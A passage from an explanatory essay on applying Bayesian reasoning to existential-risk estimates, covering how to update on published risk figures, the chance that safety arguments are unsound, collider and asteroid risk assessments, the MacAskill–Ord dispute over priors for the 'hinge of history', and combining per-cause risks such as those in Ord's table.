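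Failing that, she can try several priors for the author and see how much the answer changes. If an author who reports 10% started at 1%, the Bayes factor is 11. If he started at 2%, it is 5.4, and if he started at 5%, it is 2.1. A reader who starts at 1% then ends at 10%, 5.2% or 2.1%. The range is wide, but it rules out a lot, including any reduction in her estimate, as long as she is confident that the author became more worried.

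She shouldn't simply multiply her odds by the author's final odds. That would assume he started at 50%, so his 10% would count as strong evidence of safety and her 1% would fall to about 0.1%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplying final opinions combines the two people's priors as well as their evidence. They defend this where the author's initial judgement deserves some weight of its own, but 50% is not a neutral starting point for a rare catastrophe.

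The reader can also ignore the study's probability estimate and assess its evidence directly, though this takes more work. She asks how likely she would be to see these facts and arguments if the cause were dangerous, and how likely if it were not.

She has no other option when the published number didn't come from the study at all. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) describes an example. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculation put it slightly lower. But the Los Alamos analysis includes no such estimate and nothing from which anyone could derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an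 intermediary that Compton had made the figure up. The physical argument is good evidence that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Compton's figure adds nothing to that evidence.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

Some authors don't revise a prior. They calculate a probability from a physical theory or a model, and the result holds only if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this situation. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

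$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

A safety report gives only *P(X | A)*. The reader has to supply the rest, including the *fallback probability*, *P(X | not A)*, which is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, she thinks the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The unsound case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to her estimate, and the sound case adds about one in a billion. Her total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been unsound.

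To help estimate *P(A)*, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. An astronomer who works out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth uses a theory of gravity. She builds a model by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions and speeds, and then she calculates the path. If we assume that mistakes in calculation don't depend on the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

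$$P(A)=P(\text{theory adequate})\times P(\text{model adequate}\mid\text{theory adequate})\times P(\text{calculations correct})$$

With invented values of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the result is about 98%, so the argument has a 2% chance of failing somewhere.

The best data on error rates concern calculations. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the dose. Ord and colleagues conclude that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation is not unreasonable for people who assess risks. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

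*Probing the Improbable* gives examples of flawed models and theories, but no rates for how often they occur. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His calculations were sound, but his theory of heat didn't include radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

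Retractions provide a rough check on the whole argument. Researchers who studied a large database of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But many errors, such as rounding errors, don't change a paper's conclusion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw therefore seems reasonable for a careful argument in physics, but too low for most studies of wars, pandemics or new technologies.

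The reader bases the fallback probability on her general prior. If the argument is unsound, she should believe roughly what she would have believed about this cause without it. She should use only the part of her prior that covers this cause, because her estimate of total risk also includes the risk from all the others.

When the reported risk is tiny, the answer depends almost entirely on the reader's inputs. In the one-in-a-billion example, a fallback of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would lower the total from one in a million to about one in 90 million. Ord and colleagues only assume the 1 in 1,000, so their example gives readers a reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion figure but doesn't establish one in a million as the right replacement.

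Doubt about an argument lowers a high estimate just as it raises a very low one. Suppose an author puts the chance of a catastrophe at 40%. The reader thinks his argument is 50% likely to be sound, and without it she would put the chance at 1%:

$$0.5\times 40\%+0.5\times 1\%=20.5\%$$

The fallback hardly matters here. Lowering it to 0.1% would change the answer only to about 20%, while lowering the chance of soundness to 25% would reduce the answer to about 11%. The chance of soundness shouldn't be chosen freely, however, because someone with good reason to think the catastrophe very unlikely also has a reason to doubt an argument that it is likely.

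Ord and colleagues argue that the formula wouldn't forbid everything just because nobody can prove that, say, dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would still raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

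Someone who uses this formula shouldn't also weaken the author's Bayes factor because of the same doubts, since that would discount his estimate twice.

### The collider safety reports

Particle colliders are the best-documented test of these ideas. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might produce a *strangelet*, a lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Others worried that a collider might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, or that the later Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might create a black hole.

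The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, we would expect to see the effects on the Moon or the stars. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of stellar explosions to calculate that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in 100 million over its planned ten-year run. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, and the limits in the revised version of their paper ranged from about 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions about how strangelets form.

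Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being unsound. If the risk given an unsound argument were just 1 in 100,000, this possibility would add 3 in 100 million to the total risk, which is more than the limit Dar's group calculated.

Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument for its safety ignored survivorship bias. They corrected for it and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues present the omission as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. Anyone who agrees with Thomas that survival counts as ordinary evidence should find this example less convincing.

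The figures are upper bounds, not estimates, so they are consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which Kent thinks current theory implies. But he argues that if the bounds are to reassure us by themselves, we have to ask whether we would accept a risk as large as the bound. With a world population of 6 billion, a risk of 2 in 100 million corresponds to an average of 120 deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 to 60,000. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Yet in the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

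Dar's group also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years each. The bound allows a risk of 2 in 100 million per run. At that risk, the expected number of catastrophes over the whole period is one, and the collider would probably destroy the Earth.

In a note added in 2015, Kent examined how much evidence the Moon's survival provides. Busza and colleagues set their bounds at the level of danger where cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. If there were no danger, it would have been certain to survive, so its survival favours zero risk over a risk at the bound by a factor of only 1/0.37, or 2.7. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues required a factor of a million for their most conservative limit on natural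 extinction. Requiring the same factor here would raise the weakest of the Moon bounds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 7,000.

None of this means that RHIC was dangerous. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small negatively charged lumps of it to exist and be able to last, and the collider to be able to make them. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against these conditions convincing. The reassurance came mostly from theory, and the evidence from the Moon added little. Kent also warns against treating the theoretical arguments as independent of the evidence from the Moon and stars, because the calculations behind that evidence rely on theoretical assumptions too, and one mistake could undermine both.

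Physicists strengthened the case that the LHC was safe by adding arguments that would hold even if others failed. Giddings and Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes the LHC produced would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would already have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

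Ord and colleagues praise this structure but still find it insufficient. If the public would accept an average of 1,000 deaths, and the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the fallback probability has to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument. This seems too demanding. People sometimes give bad arguments for the safety of things that are safe anyway, and a flaw in the case against dangerous black holes wouldn't by itself make such black holes likely. The LHC has since operated for years without a catastrophe, but that was almost certain by anyone's estimate, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

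### Asteroid surveys and screening off

Beard and colleagues list asteroid impacts among the hazards whose probability researchers estimate from historical frequencies. In the early 1990s, NASA used the record of past impacts to put the chance of the Earth being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth and calculated their orbits. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) uses figures from Ord's book to show how the estimates changed.

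| Diameter of asteroid | Chance of impact in an average century | Chance in the next century, after the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10 km or more | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |

These are chances of an impact, and an impact might not cause an existential catastrophe. Newberry assumes that an impact by one of the largest asteroids would have at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction.

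The historical rate matters only because we don't know where the asteroids are. Once astronomers know that a particular asteroid will miss the Earth this century, the frequency of past impacts has no further bearing on whether it will hit. In the language of probability, the orbit *screens off* the historical rate:

$$P(\text{hit}\mid\text{orbit and historical rate})=P(\text{hit}\mid\text{orbit})$$

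The rate still applies to asteroids that nobody has found. Newberry reports that astronomers have tracked more than 95% of asteroids at least a kilometre across. If none of the tracked ones will hit, and the missing 5% are typical of asteroids that size, the remaining risk is 5% of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000. This is close to the figure in the table.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If an impact were coming, the surveys would have had about a 5% chance of missing the asteroid. If no impact were coming, they would certainly have found no asteroid on course to hit. Their failure to find one therefore has a Bayes factor of about 1/20, which lowers the probability of an impact from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

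This calculation uses the historical rate once, as the prior. The final figure, 1 in 120,000, already includes that rate for every asteroid the surveys missed. Multiplying the two as if they were separate findings would wrongly give 1 in 600 million.

Screening off doesn't always lower the estimate. The asteroid 1950 DA will pass close to the Earth in 2880. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2014 calculation that gave it a 1 in 4,000 chance of hitting. That figure comes from the asteroid's own orbit, so the historical rarity of impacts is no reason to reduce it. On 5 November 2026, the European Space Agency's *Risk list* included 2,203 asteroids with a non-zero calculated chance of impact, each with its own probability.

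The surveys have very probably found all the asteroids of 10 kilometres or more. Newberry explains that the remaining risk comes from uncertainty about the model astronomers use to estimate how many exist. This is the unsound-argument term again, and we use the historical rate as the risk if the model is wrong. The figure in the table is a hundredth of that rate, about what we would get if the surveys had a 1% chance of missing an asteroid that was going to hit Earth.

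The older method is still the best available where the catalogue has gaps. Comets spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly detect them. Newberry puts the risk of a catastrophic comet impact at about the same as that from the remaining asteroids, 1 in 120,000 per century, so including comets roughly doubles the total. For smaller asteroids, astronomers also use statistical models of the whole population. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) uses one to estimate that an asteroid more than 140 metres across is more likely to hit the Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. An asteroid 140 metres across is much too small to threaten humanity's survival.

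Astronomers can also predict asteroids' positions only for a limited time. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues report that no known asteroid of a kilometre or more is a threat in the next hundred years. But each close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in an asteroid's measured position, and after a few centuries the asteroid could be anywhere along its orbit. The orbit's shape stays predictable for longer than the asteroid's place on it, so astronomers can still rule out a collision if the orbit stays far enough from the Earth's. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues used this method to exclude impacts by most of the known kilometre-sized asteroids for the next thousand years. They found only 28 with any estimated chance of coming closer than the Moon after their positions become uncertain. The highest-ranked, 1994 PC1, has a predictable position until about 2525, and after that they have to estimate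 its close approaches statistically.

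## Whether detailed arguments can overcome a very low prior

Astronomers lowered the estimated risk of an asteroid impact by surveying the sky. Nobody can observe future pandemics or AI that way, so studies of these dangers consist mostly of arguments. Someone who starts from a very low prior may doubt that arguments alone could raise her estimate to 10% or more. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in detail for a doubt of this kind about the claim that we live at the most influential time in history, which many people who worry about existential risk believe.

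### MacAskill's base-rate argument

People usually believe this claim for one of two reasons. Some think that humanity acquired the power to destroy itself before it had the wisdom to control that power, and that the danger will pass if we survive the next few centuries. Others expect that somebody will soon build a superintelligent AI, and that its goals, or those of the people who control it, will then determine the whole future. MacAskill (2019) replied in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that there may be a vast number of centuries and only one can be the most influential. He defined the most influential time as the one when a given amount of resources, spent directly instead of invested, could do the most good for the long-term future.

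For a rough prior, he gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. This possibility alone adds a million centuries to the expected length of the future, so he gave any one century a 1 in a million chance of being the most influential. He raised that to 1 in 100,000 because the most influential century might have to fall in the first tenth of history.

He then asked how much the apparent evidence should count. If ours is the most influential century, it almost certainly looks that way to us. But people may have thought the same during the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution or the world wars. He assumed that one of the past hundred centuries would have given its inhabitants strong-seeming evidence, which he considered a conservative guess. The Bayes factor is then at most 1 divided by 0.01, or 100:

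$$\frac{1}{99{,}999}\times 100\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Reaching 1 in 10 from the same prior would take a factor of about 10,000. MacAskill put his own probability between 0.1% and 1%, but said this range felt made-up and unstable.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, restated the argument in terms of people. The claim became that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, and "the very most influential" means the top million, self-sampling gives a prior of 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, there might be a trillion trillion people to come, and the prior falls to one in a million trillion. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. (A footnote wrongly defines the Bayes factor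 as the odds after seeing the evidence, but the figure of 10 million uses the normal definition.)

MacAskill compared this with clinical trials. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of around 3 under reasonable assumptions, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments about the hinge of history were informal. They used little data and no well-understood mechanisms, and few outsiders had examined them closely. He saw no reason to give them 3 million times the weight of a well-run trial.

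### Unlikely claims and suspicious ones

A low prior alone doesn't make a claim hard to believe. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the order you see had a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet looking at the cards is enough to justify believing it. Mark Xu gives a more everyday example in *Strong evidence is common*. Perhaps one person in a million has his name, but someone who hears him say it would happily bet at 20 to 1 that it's on his driving licence. His statement therefore has a Bayes factor of 20 million, twice what MacAskill asks for.

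MacAskill accepts that evidence can overcome tiny priors, but he objects that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely, meaning that some reasonably plausible alternative would produce the same evidence. For example, if cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, you should be almost certain that the pack was new and the dealer didn't shuffle it, even if you had given that only a one in a million chance beforehand. An unshuffled new pack always comes out in order, and a shuffled one practically never does. A jumbled order gives you no such reason to doubt the shuffle, because no plausible alternative predicts that particular order.

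The alternative to accepting the hinge claim is that we are reasoning badly. Events of our own time are more vivid to us than those of the distant past or future, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to overestimate it. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the feudal lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He also lists exaggerated fears about trains, bicycles and nuclear power, but he calls these anecdotes and would like someone to study the matter properly.

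Xu's word counts for so much because people hardly ever claim his name falsely. In general, if evidence would turn up with probability *f* when the hypothesis is false, its Bayes factor is at most 1/*f*. If one century in a hundred wrongly looks like the hinge of history, looking like the hinge has a Bayes factor of at most 100, however convincing it feels to the people living in it. Out of 100,000 centuries, only one of the roughly 1,000 that looked like the hinge would be it.

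The guess of 1% is the weakest part of this argument. It treats everything that ever made a century seem momentous as the same kind of evidence. People in the Reformation may have thought their time was decisive, but they had no weapons that could destroy civilisation. If we describe our evidence more precisely, fewer past centuries share it and the factor can be larger. But most of the centuries in MacAskill's prior are in the future, and many of those may have such weapons too, so we can't estimate *f* from the past alone.

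### Ord's alternative prior

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Toby Ord agreed that our evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low prior, but he thought MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. When a series has no definite end, Ord prefers a prior that declines along it to one that is uniform up to an arbitrary end point. He had another reason in this case. Extinction can happen only once, and so can a permanent lock-in of values, so an early occurrence prevents a later one. If the chance per century is a constant *h*, the chance that the event first happens in century *n* is

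$$h(1-h)^{n-1}$$

which shrinks as *n* grows. If *h* is unknown, Laplace's flat prior gives a chance of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). That is a half for the first century, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third.

Ord applies Laplace's rule to lives instead of centuries, which gives the chance of about 1 in 20 described earlier. A Bayes factor of 2.1 is enough to raise that chance to 10%, and a clinical trial that barely reaches significance provides a larger factor.

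To MacAskill, this was like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. He pointed out that Ord had changed the question from whether we are the most influential people to whether a lock-in or an extinction will happen this century. Applied to the original question, Laplace's rule gives absurd answers. The first person ever to live would have to think she had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow her. The probabilities don't add up either. Suppose there will be exactly three people. The rule gives a total probability of

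$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac34$$

that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be.

Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for such superlatives when the population is fixed. He would use it only if nobody knew how many people there would be, or if an event at one time ruled out the same event later. Another commenter compared the first year in which anyone is called Steve, which we should expect to come fairly early, with the year with the most Steves, which could come much later. An existential catastrophe is like the first Steve, so a declining prior suits it better than a uniform one, although MacAskill's prior suits the question he was asking.

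A more serious problem for Ord is that, under his prior, the event should already have happened. Counting by centuries, the prior gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of reaching the present without it. Ord had said that anyone unsure which prior to use could mix them and still get a substantial probability. MacAskill replied that the long time without the event should reduce the weight on Ord's prior in the mixture, and Ord agreed that this might reduce or eliminate the effect of including it.

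We can check this by giving each prior a weight of 50%. MacAskill's uniform prior over 100,000 centuries gives a 98% chance that the event is not among the first 2,000, while Ord's prior, based on Laplace's rule, gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance. The weight on Ord's prior therefore falls to about 0.05%. If we instead divide everyone who has ever lived into 20 equal groups, with the people now alive as the last, the event has been absent from only 19 groups. Ord's prior gives that a 1 in 20 chance, so its weight falls only to about 5%, and the probability of the event in the present group is roughly 0.2%. That is 200 times MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000, but the number of groups is arbitrary, and using more of them would lower the weight on Ord's prior again.

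MacAskill and Ord ended up closer than you would expect from their numbers. Both think that earlier people are more likely to be influential. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, MacAskill calls Ord's prior a red herring because he wants to count earliness as evidence instead of building it into the prior. Both methods give the same answer if earliness is counted only once and given the same weight.

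### Futures of uncertain length

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has misstated the claim. People who think our time is uniquely important usually think so because humanity might soon go extinct. But MacAskill's version includes the prediction that an astronomical number of people *will* live. If we knew his version was true, we would know that humanity survives and have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction.

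Mogensen suggests replacing the actual number of people with the expected number, since someone who takes near-term extinction seriously can still expect an enormous population on average. MacAskill's tiny prior doesn't survive this change. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. If *N* is known to be *n*, self-sampling gives a 1/*n* chance that we are among the million most influential of them. If *N* is uncertain, we have to average over its possible values:

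$$\sum_n \frac1n\,P(N=n)=\mathbb{E}\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

If each remaining century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it's this one is the expected value of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries remaining, counting this one. That can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that *N* is a million. The expected value of *N* is about 900,000, and 1 divided by that is about 1 in 900,000. But the chance that this century is the most influential of those remaining is a little over 10%, because if it's the last, it's the only one remaining.

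Mogensen applies this to the present population. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last generation, that possibility alone contributes 10% of 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. Mogensen credits William Kiely with raising similar points online. MacAskill had already corrected his 2019 post in March 2020. He explained that 1/*n* was the prior assuming civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and that his target was the combined claim that we are at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead.

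Nearly all of the 10% in the example comes from the short future, which has so few centuries that it wouldn't be unusual for ours to be the most influential one left. Averaging correctly therefore doesn't make it likely that we are uniquely influential in a vast future. A commenter on MacAskill's post made the same criticism of Ord's prior.

The past doesn't support relying on the tiny prior either. At least 100 billion people have lived, so under self-sampling we have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential so far. But MacAskill believes that we are more influential than people at any earlier time, because our scientific and moral knowledge has grown. He uses this to argue that future people, who will know still more, will be more influential than we are. Mogensen notes that self-sampling makes MacAskill's belief about the past improbable too. Our century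 had a 1 in 2,000 prior chance of being the most influential so far, so anyone who is now 90% confident that it is has accepted a Bayes factor of about 18,000, mostly from informal arguments about history.

### How early we seem to be

A critical reply on the forum argued that if humanity has a vast future, living so near its beginning already makes us exceptional. If about a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, belonging to the most influential generation is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Someone who accepts that we are early has therefore already accepted nearly all of the improbability.

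It also seems plausible that early times matter more, because one disaster can reach everyone while we all live on one planet. Once people have settled distant stars, many of them will be beyond the reach of anything that happens here. Someone who still finds our position too strange to believe should probably doubt that we are early, and suspect instead that the future is short or that we live in a simulation of an early period. Neither possibility makes people who really are early less influential.

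MacAskill grants much of this. He thinks we should make a major update towards the hinge claim because we live on a single planet, in a civilisation that is small compared with what it might become. He thinks rapid economic growth is an even better argument. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy, so the present rate can't last. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within a 10,000-year stretch that includes us. He adds that this gives no reason to favour our century over others in the next few thousand years. Spread evenly over the 100 centuries in that stretch, the 10% comes to 0.1% for each.

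Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), reaches about the same number. He tries to make precise the reaction that a claim is "too wild" to believe, which he thinks usually comes from some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain what sets it apart from all the others whose founders thought the same. For the claim that this is the most important century, counting centuries gives a starting probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 if humanity's future is about as long as its past, and below 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts billions of years.

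But Karnofsky also thinks that humanity might launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within 100,000 years, or have a 10% chance of doing so within 10,000. Either assumption gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the crucial one for that launch. He puts the probability that ours is the most important century at 15% to 30%. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to that range takes a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430, which still requires strong evidence but is far smaller than 10 million.

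### A dangerous century need not be a unique one

These low priors apply to the claim that we are uniquely influential in a vast future, not to the claim that an existential catastrophe will happen this century. Humanity must survive to have a vast future, so extinction would rule one out. A person can therefore consistently give the first claim a probability of one in a million and the second a probability of one in ten.

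Suppose the existential risk this century is 10%. If it stays at 10% every century, humanity will last about ten more centuries on average, and nothing sets our century apart. If the risk drops almost to zero after this century, humanity may last for millions of centuries, and ours will have been extraordinarily important. MacAskill's argument counts against only the second possibility. It therefore affects our estimate of how much good we would do by preventing a catastrophe now, because that depends on how long humanity would then survive.

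His argument does lower the estimated danger for someone who is already confident of a long future. The critical forum reply used his original numbers to make this point. If humanity has a 0.01% chance of lasting 10 billion centuries, and every century is equally risky, the risk *r* must satisfy

$$(1-r)^{10^{10}}=10^{-4}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx 9\times10^{-10}$$

or about 1 in a billion per century. The reply suggested reasoning in the opposite direction. We know more about present dangers than about the next 10 billion centuries. If nuclear weapons alone carry a 0.1% risk per century and later centuries are no safer, humanity probably won't last much more than a thousand centuries. The assumption that our century is typical is the same in both calculations, so it can't tell us whether to expect a low risk or a short future.

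Ord made a related complaint in his exchange with MacAskill. He thought a prior that makes extinction next century almost impossible, just because the future might be long, seemed as suspicious as the claim MacAskill was attacking.

### How strong the arguments have to be

The table shows how much evidence it would take to reach 10% from the priors in this dispute.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
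|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people (MacAskill, 2020) | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |
| This is the most influential century (MacAskill, 2019) | 1 in 100,000 | About 11,000 |
| This is the crucial century for launching a galaxy-wide civilisation (Karnofsky) | 1 in 1,000 | About 110 |
| A lock-in or extinction happens this century (Laplace's rule, counting centuries) | 1 in 2,002 | About 220 |
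| A lock-in or extinction happens in the lifetime of people now alive (Laplace's rule, counting lives) | 1 in 20 | About 2 |

For an estimate of total risk, the relevant rows are the last two. Good arguments about how a catastrophe would happen could plausibly supply a factor of 2, and perhaps one of 220. A study of a single cause needs a larger factor, because the prior for that cause is only part of the total. The total shouldn't be divided evenly among causes, because the record of survival is evidence mainly against natural risks. But if Laplace's 1 in 2,002 were divided evenly among ten causes, each would start at about 1 in 20,000 and need a factor of about 2,200.

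The burden of proof also depends on how one describes the event. Karnofsky cites a report by the funder Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led, that estimated when somebody would develop AI with general human abilities. The estimate used little more than how long people had been trying, how much effort they had made and their lack of success so far. The best guess was a 20% chance by 2100. Someone who calls the same development the most important event in history may start from 1 in 10 million. Self-sampling can't settle which description to use, and it has other problems. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) calls a closely related principle highly tempting but warns that it can lead to scepticism about ordinary science.

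MacAskill's warning about false alarms still applies when the prior is higher. If people often find convincing arguments for disasters that never happen, a convincing argument is weak evidence. To claim a Bayes factor of 1,000, a reader has to believe that arguments this good turn up in at most one in a thousand cases where the danger isn't real, and nobody has a reliable count of such cases.

MacAskill later became less worried about false alarms. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that he had informally compared predictions based on a detailed understanding of how things work with those based on long-run trends, and that the detailed ones had done better on the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far better. He expected the next five to ten years to be unusual because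 investment in AI could grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

Four successes he picked informally are modest evidence, and they concern trends, which are easier to check than predictions of catastrophe. Even if they justified cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, his 2019 prior of 1 in 100,000 would rise only to about 1%. If the prior were instead Laplace's 1 in 2,002 for extinction, the same cut would raise the highest probability such arguments could support from about 5% to about 33%.

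## Carrying a finding on one risk through to the total

After a reader decides how far a study should move her estimate of one risk, she still has to work out the effect on her total, which depends on how she thinks the risks are related. In one example below, the same finding about one technology adds 2.7 percentage points to the total if the risks are separate and 7.7 points if they have a common source.

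### The limits on any total

As the opening example showed, the total can't be lower than any of its components. It can't be higher than their sum either, because the sum includes every future that contains a catastrophe and counts some of them more than once. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>k</sub> are the component risks and *T* is the total, then

$$\max_i p_i\;\le\;T\;\le\;\sum_i p_i$$

The total reaches the upper limit if no two causes would ever strike in the same future. It reaches the lower limit if the smaller dangers strike only in futures where the largest one does too. If the causes are independent, so that one striking has no bearing on whether another does, the total lies in between, and we find it by multiplying the chances of avoiding each:

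$$T=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

The upper limit assumes that the list is complete, with a remainder for causes nobody has named. Aird's database includes a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The medians for the eight causes in the database add up to only 17.6%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the respondents may have reserved at least 1.4 points for other causes. (Medians also needn't fit together perfectly, even if every respondent is consistent.)

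### Ord's table

Ord's 2020 estimates, which Dickens reproduces in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, are the most convenient set to practise on because they cover many causes. The last column below shows how much the total would rise if one estimate tripled and the others stayed the same, assuming the risks are independent.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Rise in the total if it tripled |
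|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 18.3 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 5.7 points |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 5.7 points |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 3.4 points |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.16 points |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.16 points |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.16 points |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 points |
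| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 points |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 0.001 points |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Less than 0.001 points |

Ord's estimates for the individual risks add up to about 19.0%. If the causes were independent, the total would be about 17.8%. His stated total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%, which is lower than both but well above 10%, his estimate for AI alone and the lowest the total could be.

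A total below 17.8%, the figure for independent risks, implies that the catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures. Even independent risks overlap somewhat, which is why 17.8% is 1.1 points less than the sum of the individual risks. A total of 16.7% requires about twice as much overlap. If the extra overlap came entirely from AI and engineered pandemics, AI would have to be about 47% likely to cause a catastrophe in the futures where an engineered pandemic would cause one, compared with 10% overall. Some dependence of this kind is plausible, since governments that can't cooperate would probably handle both dangers badly.

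But the gap means little, because a total of 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Ord also warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird finds even that surprisingly precise for such a subject. A threefold error in the AI estimate alone could put the total as low as 11.8% or as high as 36.1%.

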